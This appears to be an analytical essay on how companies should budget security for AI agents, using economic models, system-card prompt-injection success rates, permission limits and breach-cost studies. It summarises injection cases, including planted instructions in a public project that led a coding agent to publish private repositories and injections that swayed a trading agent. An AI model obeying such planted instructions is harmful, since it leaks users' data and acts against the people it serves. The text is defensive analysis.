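In Callegaro and colleagues' model, the rate of attacks varies over time, but the company cannot influence it. The baseline is 27 attacks a year. Each attack raises the yearly rate by 9, and the increase fades with a half-life of about 17 days, so attacks arrive in bursts and total about 61 a year. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. Protection loses value at a rate of 20% a year, and the company can change its spending at any moment, though the model penalizes sudden large outlays. Without added protection, 65% of attacks succeed and each success costs $10,000 on average, for an expected yearly loss of $395,000. The best adaptive policy cuts that to $142,000.

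This adaptive policy raised the net benefit by 15% over the best constant rate of spending for a company that started with almost no protection, and by 2.6% for one that already had $20,000 worth. Most of the 15% probably comes from spending early in the year rather than from reacting to attacks, because a fixed schedule based on the correct average number of attacks came within 1% of the adaptive policy. Some of the advantage of spending early may also be an artefact of the model, which stops after one year and places little value on the protection left at the end.

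They also found that the company should spend substantially more when attacks cluster more. They increased clustering by making the bursts fade more slowly, but by their formula this also raises the number of attacks from about 33 to 61 a year, so the result reflects both clustering and a higher number of attacks.

They show, counterintuitively, that a company whose protection loses nearly two-thirds of its value in a year should spend less than one whose protection lasts, because each dollar buys less. If a $100,000 redesign of the support agent keeps working for three years, the company should compare the cost with three years of expected losses, or $600,000, which puts it well within the limit.

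Clusters are temporary, but attackers' abilities may grow from year to year. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates protective effort that wears off from structural prevention that lasts. When attackers' abilities keep growing, the growth rate is what matters, and comparing levels at one moment is no longer enough. The paper treats that rate as given and calls estimating it a "binding open problem".

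### Updating the inputs

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou applied the original model to AI-era threats in "Cybersecurity Budgeting: A Cyber Risk Perspective", published on 28 August 2026. Their university's Smith School of Business, in *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), summarized it. The paper lists eight difficulties in setting a security budget:

- Savings from attacks that never happened are invisible.
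- The probability of a breach is extremely uncertain.
- Losses are hard to quantify, above all catastrophic ones.
- So is the productivity of security spending.
- Attacks are growing more sophisticated quickly.
- Some costs spill over to customers and suppliers.
- The executive who controls the budget, often the finance chief, is often not the one responsible for security.
- Disclosure rules add compliance work for listed companies.

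The 37% figure is still a benchmark that spending generally should not exceed. Mercer (2026), in *Cybersecurity budget research puts expected losses ahead of spending targets*, notes that the paper offers an economic framework but does not test whether companies that adopt it suffer fewer attacks.

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou respond to the objection that the model is static by arguing that a company can keep updating its estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of its spending as new information arrives. This is a reasonable answer when the threat changes slowly, and simulations by Callegaro and colleagues support it.

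But a company learns very little about its risk from a few years without a breach. A company whose agent has a 5% chance of a breach each year will get through five years without one 77% of the time, compared with 95% of the time if the chance is 1%. Over five years, the AI models, the tools and the attacks will also all have changed. The company would have to update its estimate mostly from tests in which it attacks its own agent and from other companies' incidents. Tests can measure how often an attack succeeds but not how often real attackers will try.

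If a control follows an S-curve, more accurate inputs also won't make the divisor formula valid, because the formula assumes a different curve.

Updating also doesn't account for attackers who respond to defences. Gordon himself wrote in 2025 that defenders have no dominant strategy, meaning no strategy is best whatever the attackers do. When attackers respond, the chance of an attack depends partly on what the company spends, so last year's figure reflects how attackers responded to last year's defences. The company that could have ended the attacks for $40,000 would observe one attack every year, enter that frequency correctly, and keep spending $34,700.

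## What security spending buys for an agent

A company can attack its own support agent to measure how often the attacks work, but Gordon and Loeb's model requires the probability of a breach over a whole year at every level of spending. Nobody seems to have published these probabilities for prompt injection. Developers do publish success rates per attempt, but converting those into yearly breach probabilities at each level of spending requires assumptions that can't be checked with those tests.

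### Success per attempt

Developers release a system card with each major model, reporting its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes five sets of results on prompt injection. Each test measured how often the agent followed the hidden instructions.

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | With injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
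| Gray Swan's benchmark | 37 | up to 15 | 0.1% | not tested |
| Coding, automated attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

The filters are programs that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, a second program also blocked dangerous actions.

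Gray Swan, a security firm, built the first benchmark with British and American government institutes. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Their goals include stealing data, destroying files and making payments. These attacks are fixed, so a model that resists all of them may still be vulnerable to a new one. In the coding and screen tests, by contrast, Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks discovery with every attempt.

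For this one model, the attack success rate varies by a factor of about 800, from 0.07% to 57%, depending on the task and the attacker's skill. The support agent reads mail and queries a database, so its work most resembles the tool-use part of Gray Swan's benchmark, where the success rate within fifteen attempts was 0.0%. That is encouraging, but it covers only attacks that already exist.

Choosing a model is also a security decision. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most other rivals.

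Security rankings can reverse from one test to another, though, leading buyers who rely on different tests to choose different models. OpenAI's August 2026 figures, as given in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, put the success rate of hidden instructions at 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, making Luna the safest of the three. In the July results that Anthropic published from Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna was the weakest, with a 43.9% success rate within fifteen attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

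Scores for the same model also change over time. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and several hundred attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited its zero failures in 129 browsing scenarios with all safeguards on. In September, the stronger automated attacker broke Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, succeeding on 91% of attempts without filters and 18% with them. Both results can be true because browsing and coding are different tasks, but the headline was premature for agents in general.

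The 9.26% in the table mostly measures an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs a classifier that sends requests resembling cyberattacks to Opus 4.8, and in that coding test it sent 95% of the requests there. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups probably differ, since the classifier picks out the most suspicious requests. Still, a safeguard against one danger seems to have increased exposure to another, which contradicts the assumption that each control multiplies the risk by its own factor.

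These rates also go out of date faster than a yearly budget does. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 figures on 3 August 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. By then Fable 5.1 also had a successor. Newer models are not always safer against injection. Attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 than against Fable 5.1, a newer and larger model, in both the first coding test and the browsing test without filters.

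### From one attempt to a year

If attempts succeed or fail independently, each with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%, as with the hundred emails to the support address. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%. With 1,000 attempts a year, the same tenfold improvement lowers the yearly chance only from almost 100% to 63%.

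Nobody outside the attackers knows n, the number of attempts. The 5% yearly chance of a breach assumed for the support agent would fit about 73 attempts a year with a 0.07% chance of success each, five attempts a year with a 1% chance each, or one attempt every eleven years by someone as good as the stronger coding attacker. Attempts take little effort, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Some successful attempts will do no harm, since an agent can follow a hidden instruction without leaking customer data.

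Repeated attempts can also succeed when the measured success rate is zero. The browsing testers saw no successes in 1,100 attempts with safeguards on. If the true rate were 0.27%, they would still have had a 5% chance of seeing none, and 100 attempts at that rate would have a 24% chance of at least one success.

However, real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which attacks on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 79% by the eighth. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a similar curve for an earlier model, with success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Independence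 would predict 38% after ten, close to the reported rate, but 99% after a hundred.

The most likely explanation is that some set-ups have a weakness that many attempts exploit, while others have none that this attacker can reach. Suppose one company in ten runs an agent that 10% of attempts breach, and the other nine run agents that no attempt breaches. The average success rate is 1%, yet after 100 attempts on each company, only about 10% of the companies have been breached, rather than the 63% expected if every agent had a 1% success rate. Each company needs to know which group it is in, and it can find out, at least in part, by testing its own agent, but not from a published average. This makes testing worth paying for even though it blocks no attacks itself.

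### When the first dollars buy almost nothing

Filters cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 57% of attempts to 13%. But that attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts at each, down from 38 without the filters. A company whose attackers can keep trying would have paid for a large improvement per attempt and gained very little protection over the year. The next improvement of the same size would add more protection, so returns would be increasing.

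The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose an agent with no protection would suffer 20 successful attacks a year on average, perhaps from 2,000 attempts at 1% each. Suppose also that spending z lowers that average smoothly, dividing it by e (about 2.7) for every 1/k dollars. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year is

1 − exp(−20e^(−kz))

Let a breach cost $4 million, and let 1/k be a tenth of that, or $400,000.

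| Yearly spending | Successful attacks expected | Chance of at least one | Expected loss left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 100% | $4.00m | $4.00m |
| $400,000 | 7.4 | 99.9% | $4.00m | $4.40m |
| $800,000 | 2.7 | 93% | $3.73m | $4.53m |
| $1,200,000 | 1.0 | 63% | $2.52m | $3.72m |
| $1,600,000 | 0.37 | 31% | $1.23m | $2.83m |
| $2,075,000 | 0.11 | 11% | $0.42m | $2.50m |
| $2,400,000 | 0.05 | 5% | $0.19m | $2.59m |

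The first $400,000 cuts successful attacks from twenty a year to about seven but barely reduces the expected loss, because seven are still enough to empty the database. Each additional dollar prevents more loss than the one before until the company expects one successful attack a year, after which returns diminish. The best amount to spend is about $2,075,000, or 52% of the expected loss. Stopping at the 37% limit, about $1,470,000, would raise the combined annual cost of security and expected loss by roughly $560,000.

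Hausken assumed his S-curve, which also breaks the limit. Here, repeated attempts produce an S-curve even though each dollar removes the same share of successful attacks. This curve is not log-convex, so Lelarge's proof doesn't cover it.

These results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that attack attempts are independent. If they are clustered, as seen with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the average company's yearly chance of a breach is lower, although a company that has the vulnerability still faces something like the curve in the table. The second is that the company loses its data only once, however many attacks succeed. If each success cost a separate $4 million, the expected loss without protection would be $80 million, spending would again have diminishing returns, and the best amount to spend would be about $2,120,000. That is almost the same budget, but it is under 3% of the expected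 loss instead of 52%. A rule that sets the budget as a percentage of expected loss therefore depends heavily on how the company counts repeated losses.

The S-curve effect nearly vanishes for an agent that starts with a 5% yearly chance of a breach, because a second successful attack in the same year is very unlikely. It is a problem for agents that receive a lot of hostile traffic or start with little protection. An agent that handles a support address open to the whole internet could well be one of them, but there is no public data on how many attacks such an address receives.

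### Filters, permissions and reviewers

Filters and model training lower the chance that each attack attempt succeeds, while narrower permissions mainly lower the cost of a successful attack. Which is the better purchase depends on how many attacks already get through. The table compares the filters from the first coding test, which cut success per attempt from 9.26% to 2.05%, with permissions that halve the cost of a $4 million breach. It shows the expected loss that each would prevent in a year if attempts are independent.

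| Control | Agent with a 5% yearly chance of a breach | Agent expecting 20 successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | $155,000 | $48,000 |
| Permissions that halve the loss | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |

Limits on an agent's permissions keep their value even when attacks are certain to get through, while filters lose most of their value. This favours spending on permission limits first wherever the number of attempts is unknown.

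The effect of filters also varies. They cut the success rate against Opus 5 in the first coding test from 2.68% to 0.39%. They had no measurable effect for Fable 5.1 in the screen test, where only two of 2,800 attempts had succeeded anyway. They reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 only from 19% to 16%. A single effectiveness value for "filters" in the Gordon–Loeb formula would hide this variation.

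Permissions have a further advantage, which Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, set out formally. A warning in the agent's instructions asks the model to respect a boundary, but the forbidden data or tool is still within its reach. Enforcement takes the data away before the model sees it, or rejects the action afterwards. Suppose enforcement fails to remove the forbidden item one time in ten, the model invents it unprompted one time in a thousand, and a final check misses one violation in twenty. Their formula then limits the chance of a forbidden action to

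0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.5%

per attempt, however clever the hidden text is. They tested the idea only on two very small models, and their tests counted only exact copies of marked secrets, so a paraphrased leak would have escaped them. But the bound itself doesn't rest on how well a model resists persuasion.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) illustrates how an agent's permissions affect the size of a loss. Wang and Saxena attacked an AI agent that traded 15 US stocks with $20,000 of buying power. Prompt injections changed its decisions 14% of the time, and false news reports did so 62% of the time. Each successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 in the attacker's chosen direction. The agent would not necessarily lose all of that money, but a $5,000 trading limit would have capped its exposure at $5,000. Filters that look for hidden instructions would not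 stop the false reports, which contain no instructions. GPT-5 resisted the most effective kind of false report no better than an older model did.

Another control is human review. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that users confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that people who click through without reading create only an illusion of oversight. The cost of review rises with the agent's workload, whatever the threat. If an employee paid $30 an hour takes one minute to check a reply, review costs 50 cents a reply, or $5,000 for every 10,000 replies. A reviewer would probably notice another customer's address in an email but miss the same address encoded in a web link. No published rate lets a company estimate how many leaks its reviewers would catch, so review is even harder to place on a breach probability curve than a filter is.

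### What defences cost in usefulness

A control's price is only part of what a company gives up to use it. Of the 41 published defences that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 33 need extra computing, and 18 of those use a second language model. Seven require a large redesign of the agent, eight require a new prompt structure and four require a different model. The other 22 are external add-ons. Ten defences need a person to set rules or grant permission.

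Computing is the easiest of these costs to price. With the slowest defence tested, the agent took three times as long to run, processed 1.8 times as much input text and produced 2.7 times as much output as it did unprotected. Since providers usually charge by the amount of text, an agent with a $10,000 yearly model bill would cost between $7,800 and $17,400 more a year to run. That is affordable beside a $200,000 expected loss, though customers would wait longer for replies.

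The loss of usefulness can be much larger. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences can't support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on something it reads during the task. For example, a support agent routinely takes an order number from a customer's email, looks up the order, and offers a cancellation only if the parcel hasn't left. One of the tested defences blocked unauthorized tool calls almost completely, but it refused so much work that the agent's usefulness score fell below 0.3 even without an attack. When attackers altered a value or condition that the agent legitimately had to read, even the strong defences did little better than no defence.

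These tests used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the survey came out, so the exact scores may not hold for current agents. But for any agent, z in the Gordon–Loeb formula should include the value of the work that a control prevents. For every $100,000 a year that the agent saves the company, a defence that blocks a tenth of its work costs $10,000, even if the software is free. If the example agent saves $300,000 a year, such a defence uses up $30,000 of the $34,700 that the formula recommends, leaving $4,700 for licences and engineers.

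Security spending also has diminishing returns because later restrictions take away more of the agent's usefulness. The first restrictions usually remove access that the agent never needed, but later ones remove access that it uses every day. A company that ignores this loss will overestimate the net benefit of later controls and buy too many of them.

### Where breaches of AI systems begin

All of this assumes that prompt injection is how the data gets out. IBM (2026) published evidence that other routes matter at least as much. In an IBM-sponsored study, the Ponemon Institute surveyed 602 organizations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and misconfigured cloud settings, each at 27%. If the two groups don't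 overlap, ordinary weaknesses around the AI account for just over half of the cases.

These shares are based on about 120 organizations, so each is uncertain by about eight percentage points. They are also self-reported, and victims may undercount injections because a misconfigured server is much easier to find after a breach than a hidden sentence in an old email. An injection may also have arrived through a compromised plug-in. The survey covers all kinds of AI systems, not only agents. IBM also sells security software, although this finding favours routine maintenance over new products.

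Erin Kenneally, who works on insurance for AI risks, has a figure that seems to contradict IBM's. According to Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Kenneally collected 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard cyber control would have interrupted or reduced the harm in each. She found no control that applied in 329 of them, about 92%, and found that a control would have partly helped in the other 28.

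The disagreement is mostly about what to count. Kenneally's incidents include fabricated legal citations, discrimination and harmful chatbot answers. Two-step logins and software patches were never meant to prevent those, so the high percentage is unsurprising. Ponemon asked only organizations that had suffered a breach. Setting a budget against data theft requires knowing the share of thefts that standard controls would have stopped, but the 92% is a share of a much broader set of incidents. Kenneally's sources also lean towards harms that reach the news, which a quiet theft of customer records may never do.

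Kenneally also has an interest in the answer. She is chief executive and co-founder of DLTASKOP, which aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, and its business case is stronger if insurers can learn little from existing cyber controls. She had also argued the point before she had this count. In *Artificial Insurance*, she compared insurance cover and controls across 15 categories of AI risk and concluded that conventional insurance fits them badly. This doesn't make her coding wrong, but it is one person's judgement on cases where "would have helped" is often debatable. Her figure is a fair warning to a company worried about everything an agent might do wrong, including giving bad advice. IBM's figures are a closer guide for data theft.

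Injection filters are worth less if some breaches have other causes. If half of the support agent's 5% yearly chance of a breach comes from stolen access keys, weak plug-ins and bad cloud settings, the filters that saved $155,000 a year in the earlier comparison would save only about $78,000. Even a perfect defence against injection would leave the company with a 2.5% yearly chance of losing $4 million. Some of the cheapest protection for the agent may therefore be work the company should be doing anyway, such as replacing old access keys and checking its cloud settings. That work also protects the company's other systems, so only part of its cost belongs in the agent's budget.

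## Limiting an agent's authority as a security decision

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company starts with a given level of risk and chooses only how much to spend on reducing it. A company that deploys an agent creates much of the risk itself, because it decides how widely to use the agent and how much authority to give it, meaning what data and systems it can access and what actions it can take.

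*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how easily that exposure can exceed what a task requires. A developer asks a coding agent to summarize the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The task needs two read-only tools. But if the developer connects the agent with an older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools that work in every project the developer can open, and 16 of them can make changes. In one reported attack, instructions planted in a public project steered an agent into reading its user's private projects and publishing them. A token limited to reading one project would have prevented that. But the developer's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, so the broad token is tempting.

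### Choosing deployment and protection together

In a model published in 2026, Choi lets a company choose deployment and security spending at the same time. The model has five quantities, all of them index numbers and not dollars or percentages:

- α is deployment, or how widely the company uses the agent.
- θ is the agent's capability.
- μ is organizational readiness, such as redesigned workflows and tidy data, which makes the agent more useful whatever its capability.
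- λ is loss magnitude, or how much damage a breach does given how well the company has walled off its systems.
- d is security spending in the period.

The company's profit from the agent is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − λα²θ/(α + d) − d

Each unit of deployment earns θ + μ. The α²/2 term is friction, since coordination gets harder as use spreads. The third term is the expected loss, which is the breach probability, α/(α + d), times the damage, λαθ. With no spending the probability is 1, but it covers only the extra exposure the agent adds, so it doesn't mean the whole company is certain to suffer a breach.

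For a given α, another unit of d reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². Setting that equal to 1, the cost of the unit, gives α + d = α√(λθ), and so

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

when λθ is above 1. If λθ is 1 or less, even the first unit of protection saves no more than it costs, and the company spends nothing.

For a fixed α, this is Gordon and Loeb's divisor family with b = 1, a starting vulnerability of 100% and a = 1/α, so the best spending is still at most a quarter of the expected loss. The new element is that deployment choices can change α, and halving it halves both the damage from a breach and the cost of any given cut in the breach probability.

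To find the best deployment, substitute d* back into the profit function. The remaining expected loss is α√(λθ) and the spending is α√(λθ) − α, so together they cost (2√(λθ) − 1)α. That leaves

π = (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

which is largest at

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

This matches Choi's published result. When λθ is 1 or less, the best deployment is μ + θ(1 − λ) instead. Choi also assumes that λ is below μ + 1, because otherwise the company might do best to switch the agent off.

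### The deployment paradox

Better agents should get more use, but the formula allows the opposite. The table takes λ = 4 and μ = 4.

| Capability θ | Deployment if breaches cost nothing | Best deployment α* | Best spending d* | Breach probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.34 | 2.46 | 35% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 17% | 2 |

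Choi calls the fall from 2 to 1 the deployment paradox. Going from θ = 1 to θ = 2 raises what each unit of deployment earns by 1, but it raises the cost of protection and breaches per unit by 1.66, from 3 to 4.66. That cost grows with the square root of capability, so earnings rise faster than cost once θ passes λ, which is 4 here. The company deploys less because a more powerful agent costs more to keep safe, even though the probability of a breach falls all the way down the table.

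The same arithmetic can justify turning down an upgrade. With λ = 4, a company running an agent with θ = 1 would earn a quarter as much from one with θ = 4, and it would gain from upgrading only if the new agent's capability were above 9. Choi considers one company on its own and concedes that rivals who adopt the better agent could force it to upgrade.

Costs to outsiders strengthen the case for using the agent less. If each breach costs customers and partners half as much as it costs the company, the loss magnitude is 6 for society and 4 for the company. At θ = 4, the best deployment for society is then zero, but the company would still choose 1.

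### When the paradox disappears

The result depends on the θ in the damage term λαθ. Choi assumes that companies give more capable agents more authority, because the valuable uses need it, while their access controls lag behind. A stolen instruction then does more damage through a more capable agent.

Choi also relaxes this assumption by letting authority grow as θ^γ. The original model has γ = 1. At γ = 0 a more capable agent gets no extra authority, and Choi concludes that the paradox then disappears. Here is the best deployment for several values of γ, again with λ = 4 and μ = 4.

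| Capability θ | Authority stays fixed (γ = 0) | Grows with the square root (γ = 0.5) | Grows in proportion (γ = 1) | Grows with the square (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.34 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 7.07 | 2 | 0 |

A company doesn't need perfect access controls, because slowing the growth of the agent's authority is enough to remove the fall over this range. But if authority grows faster than capability, the company may do best to abandon the agent.

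The paradox also disappears when λ is 1 or less. At θ = 4, cutting λ from 4 to 1 raises the best deployment from 1 to 5 and profit from 0.5 to 12.5. Security spending also rises, from 3 to 5, because the company uses the agent much more.

Choi treats λ as inherited, since rebuilding the barriers between systems takes years. A company may rationally leave most of λ in place. If lowering λ by an amount I costs 2I², the best plan at θ = 4 cuts λ only from 4 to about 3.6. At half that cost, the best plan would be to remove λ entirely, so the best plan can change sharply with the cost of the work.

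### Evidence on excessive privileges

Choi cites industry surveys to support the assumption that controls lag. Most of the figures come from Baron (2026), *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, and 79% agreed that agents create access routes that are hard to monitor. Only 22% said their organizations apply access rules to agents very consistently.

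The 74% figure reflects respondents' opinions rather than a count of permissions. It combines the 53% who agreed somewhat with the 21% who agreed strongly. Of the organizations surveyed, 18% used no agents. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Baron also didn't ask whether more capable agents get more access, information needed for Choi's model.

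Another vendor-backed survey, which asked a different question, had a contrasting result. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of 202 IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, though only 33% had done the work to ensure it. People may well believe that excess access is common in general but rare in their own company.

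Choi's 97% figure comes from IBM (2025), which studied 600 organizations. About 78 of them (13%) had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked AI access controls. The figure alone doesn't show that lacking these controls raises the risk of a breach, because most organizations without an AI breach might have lacked them too.

About one in five organizations in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) had an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Across the whole sample, 60% did not use access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 52% of the organizations without an AI breach lacked controls. The gap is large, but victims judged whether their controls had been "proper" after those controls failed, which may have inflated the 92%.

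Teleport (2026), another seller of access controls, reported an even wider gap. In its study of 205 infrastructure and security leaders, the incident rate was 76% for those with over-privileged AI systems and 17% for those that limited AI to the privileges each task needed. The overall rate was 59%, which includes incidents that respondents strongly suspected but had not confirmed. If the two groups make up the whole sample, these rates imply that the group that limited privileges has about 60 companies and about ten incidents. Companies that use AI more heavily probably also grant it more access, so the survey can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of deployment, which are different quantities in Choi's model.

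### Does authority follow capability?

In a user study reported in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes, so an agent that makes fewer mistakes would presumably end up with more access.

Usage data suggest that habit also affects how much authority users give an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas growth driven purely by capability should have jumped with each new model. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience.

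The best measurement of how much authority users give agents comes from settings files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These are developers setting permissions for their own tool, and a company connecting an agent to its customer database may be more careful.

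Excess access also predates agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a cloud-security vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. If companies give every agent, weak or strong, far more access than it needs, γ is close to zero and λ is high. Breaches would then be expensive, but upgrading to a better agent wouldn't raise their cost. The paradox would disappear because even weak agents already had too much access.

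A more capable agent doesn't have to be given more authority. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, however capable it is.

### A theory without estimates

Choi's model is theoretical, and nobody has estimated it from data. Choi notes that no dataset records how much authority companies give AI systems at different levels of capability. The model also assumes a passive attacker and a single period, and it represents all deployment with one number, whereas a real company could move its agent to less sensitive work and keep using it.

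Choi assigns values of λ to industries by dividing each one's breach cost in IBM's 2024 figures by the global average of $4.88 million. Healthcare gets 2.00, financial services 1.25 and retail 0.71, so healthcare can show the paradox and retail cannot. The ranking is reasonable, but the cut-off is arbitrary. If Choi had set healthcare's cost equal to 1, no industry would show the paradox. Choi acknowledges that the thresholds depend on this scaling and presents the numbers as illustrations.

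The theory is at least testable. If high-loss companies with weak access controls expand their use of agents as the agents improve, with no dip or flattening, Choi accepts that the paradox doesn't describe them.

### Limiting the support agent

The example agent shows the same trade-off in dollars rather than Choi's index numbers. With full access to the customer database, its expected loss is $200,000 a year, and the best security budget is $34,700, for a total cost of $79,400. If the company restricts how many records the agent can reach, so that a breach would cost $400,000 instead of $4 million, the expected loss falls to $20,000, the best budget to about $4,100 and the total cost to about $18,300.

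The restriction saves about $61,000 a year. If the agent's work is worth $300,000 a year, the company should accept the restriction as long as it reduces that value by less than about a fifth. The restriction also cuts the security budget by almost nine-tenths while making the company safer, so a small budget can result from good access limits rather than neglect.

A fixed limit is crude because the agent may need wide access for only one request in fifty. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small baseline of access and get more for a short time when needed, within bounds its owner sets. Each temporary increase draws on a budget that refills over time, and more powerful access uses more of it. They have not yet tested whether this works in practice.

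The scheme also forbids some combinations within one session, including a wider version of Willison's trifecta that treats the power to change things like the power to send data out. The support agent would break that rule whenever it answered an email about an order, so an employee would have to send its replies, at about 50 cents each on the earlier assumptions. Even if employees caught every leak, this would cost less than full access with the best security budget only up to about 159,000 replies a year.

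## What a data breach costs

Every budget so far for the support agent has used a breach cost of $4 million. This is close to the best-known published average, from the Ponemon Institute's yearly study for IBM. Researchers who work from public records put the cost of a typical breach nearer $200,000. If the yearly chance of a breach is 5% and $10,000 of controls halves the risk, a $4 million loss justifies spending $34,700 a year, while a $200,000 loss justifies spending nothing.

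### The IBM and Ponemon average

In July 2026, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on a survey of 602 breached organizations. Breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malware, averaged $6 million. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly reported $6 million as the overall average and $4.99 million as the previous year's. The IBM report also gives a $6 million figure for model inversion, an attack that extracts private training data from a model.

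Neither $6 million figure is about agents that leak data after a prompt injection. The nearest category is breaches of AI systems. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists prompt injection among the costlier kinds. But only about a fifth of the organizations had a breach of an AI system, so the average for each type of attack is based on a small group.

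IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* draws on 3,470 interviews with executives, finance chiefs and IT staff at 600 breached organizations, about six at each. The researchers asked about four groups of activities: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people, responding afterwards (credit monitoring, legal costs, fines), and lost business. Interviewees marked each cost on a number line instead of handing over accounts, which protected confidentiality and encouraged more of them to answer. They then estimated indirect and opportunity costs separately. The researchers kept no information that would identify an organization, so outsiders cannot check any of the costs.

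Ponemon picks the organizations by judgement, not at random, so IBM warns against applying margins of error or confidence intervals to the results. IBM also acknowledges that nobody tested whether organizations that declined to take part had different costs. It believes the sample leans towards organizations with mature security programmes. That probably lowers the average cost, though such organizations also tend to be large, which would raise it.

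The study leaves out very small and very large breaches. IBM's 2026 sample runs from 2,590 to 115,380 exposed records. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review of loss studies by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives figures for 5,467 breaches of known size in a public database. Half exposed no more than 2,200 records, fewer than the smallest breach in IBM's sample, and nearly a tenth (468) exposed at least 100,000, which is close to or above the sample's upper end. The study therefore does not cover the largest breach that a company could face if its support agent can reach a million customer records.

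Much of the average is also an estimate of lost sales. Detection, escalation and lost business together make up about 63% of it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). CISA calculated that removing opportunity costs lowered Ponemon's 2017 average for the United States from $7.35 million to $3.32 million, and noted that damage assessments usually don't allow such costs. A company setting a budget should count the customers it would really lose, but more than half of that 2017 average came from the costs that interviewees found hardest to measure.

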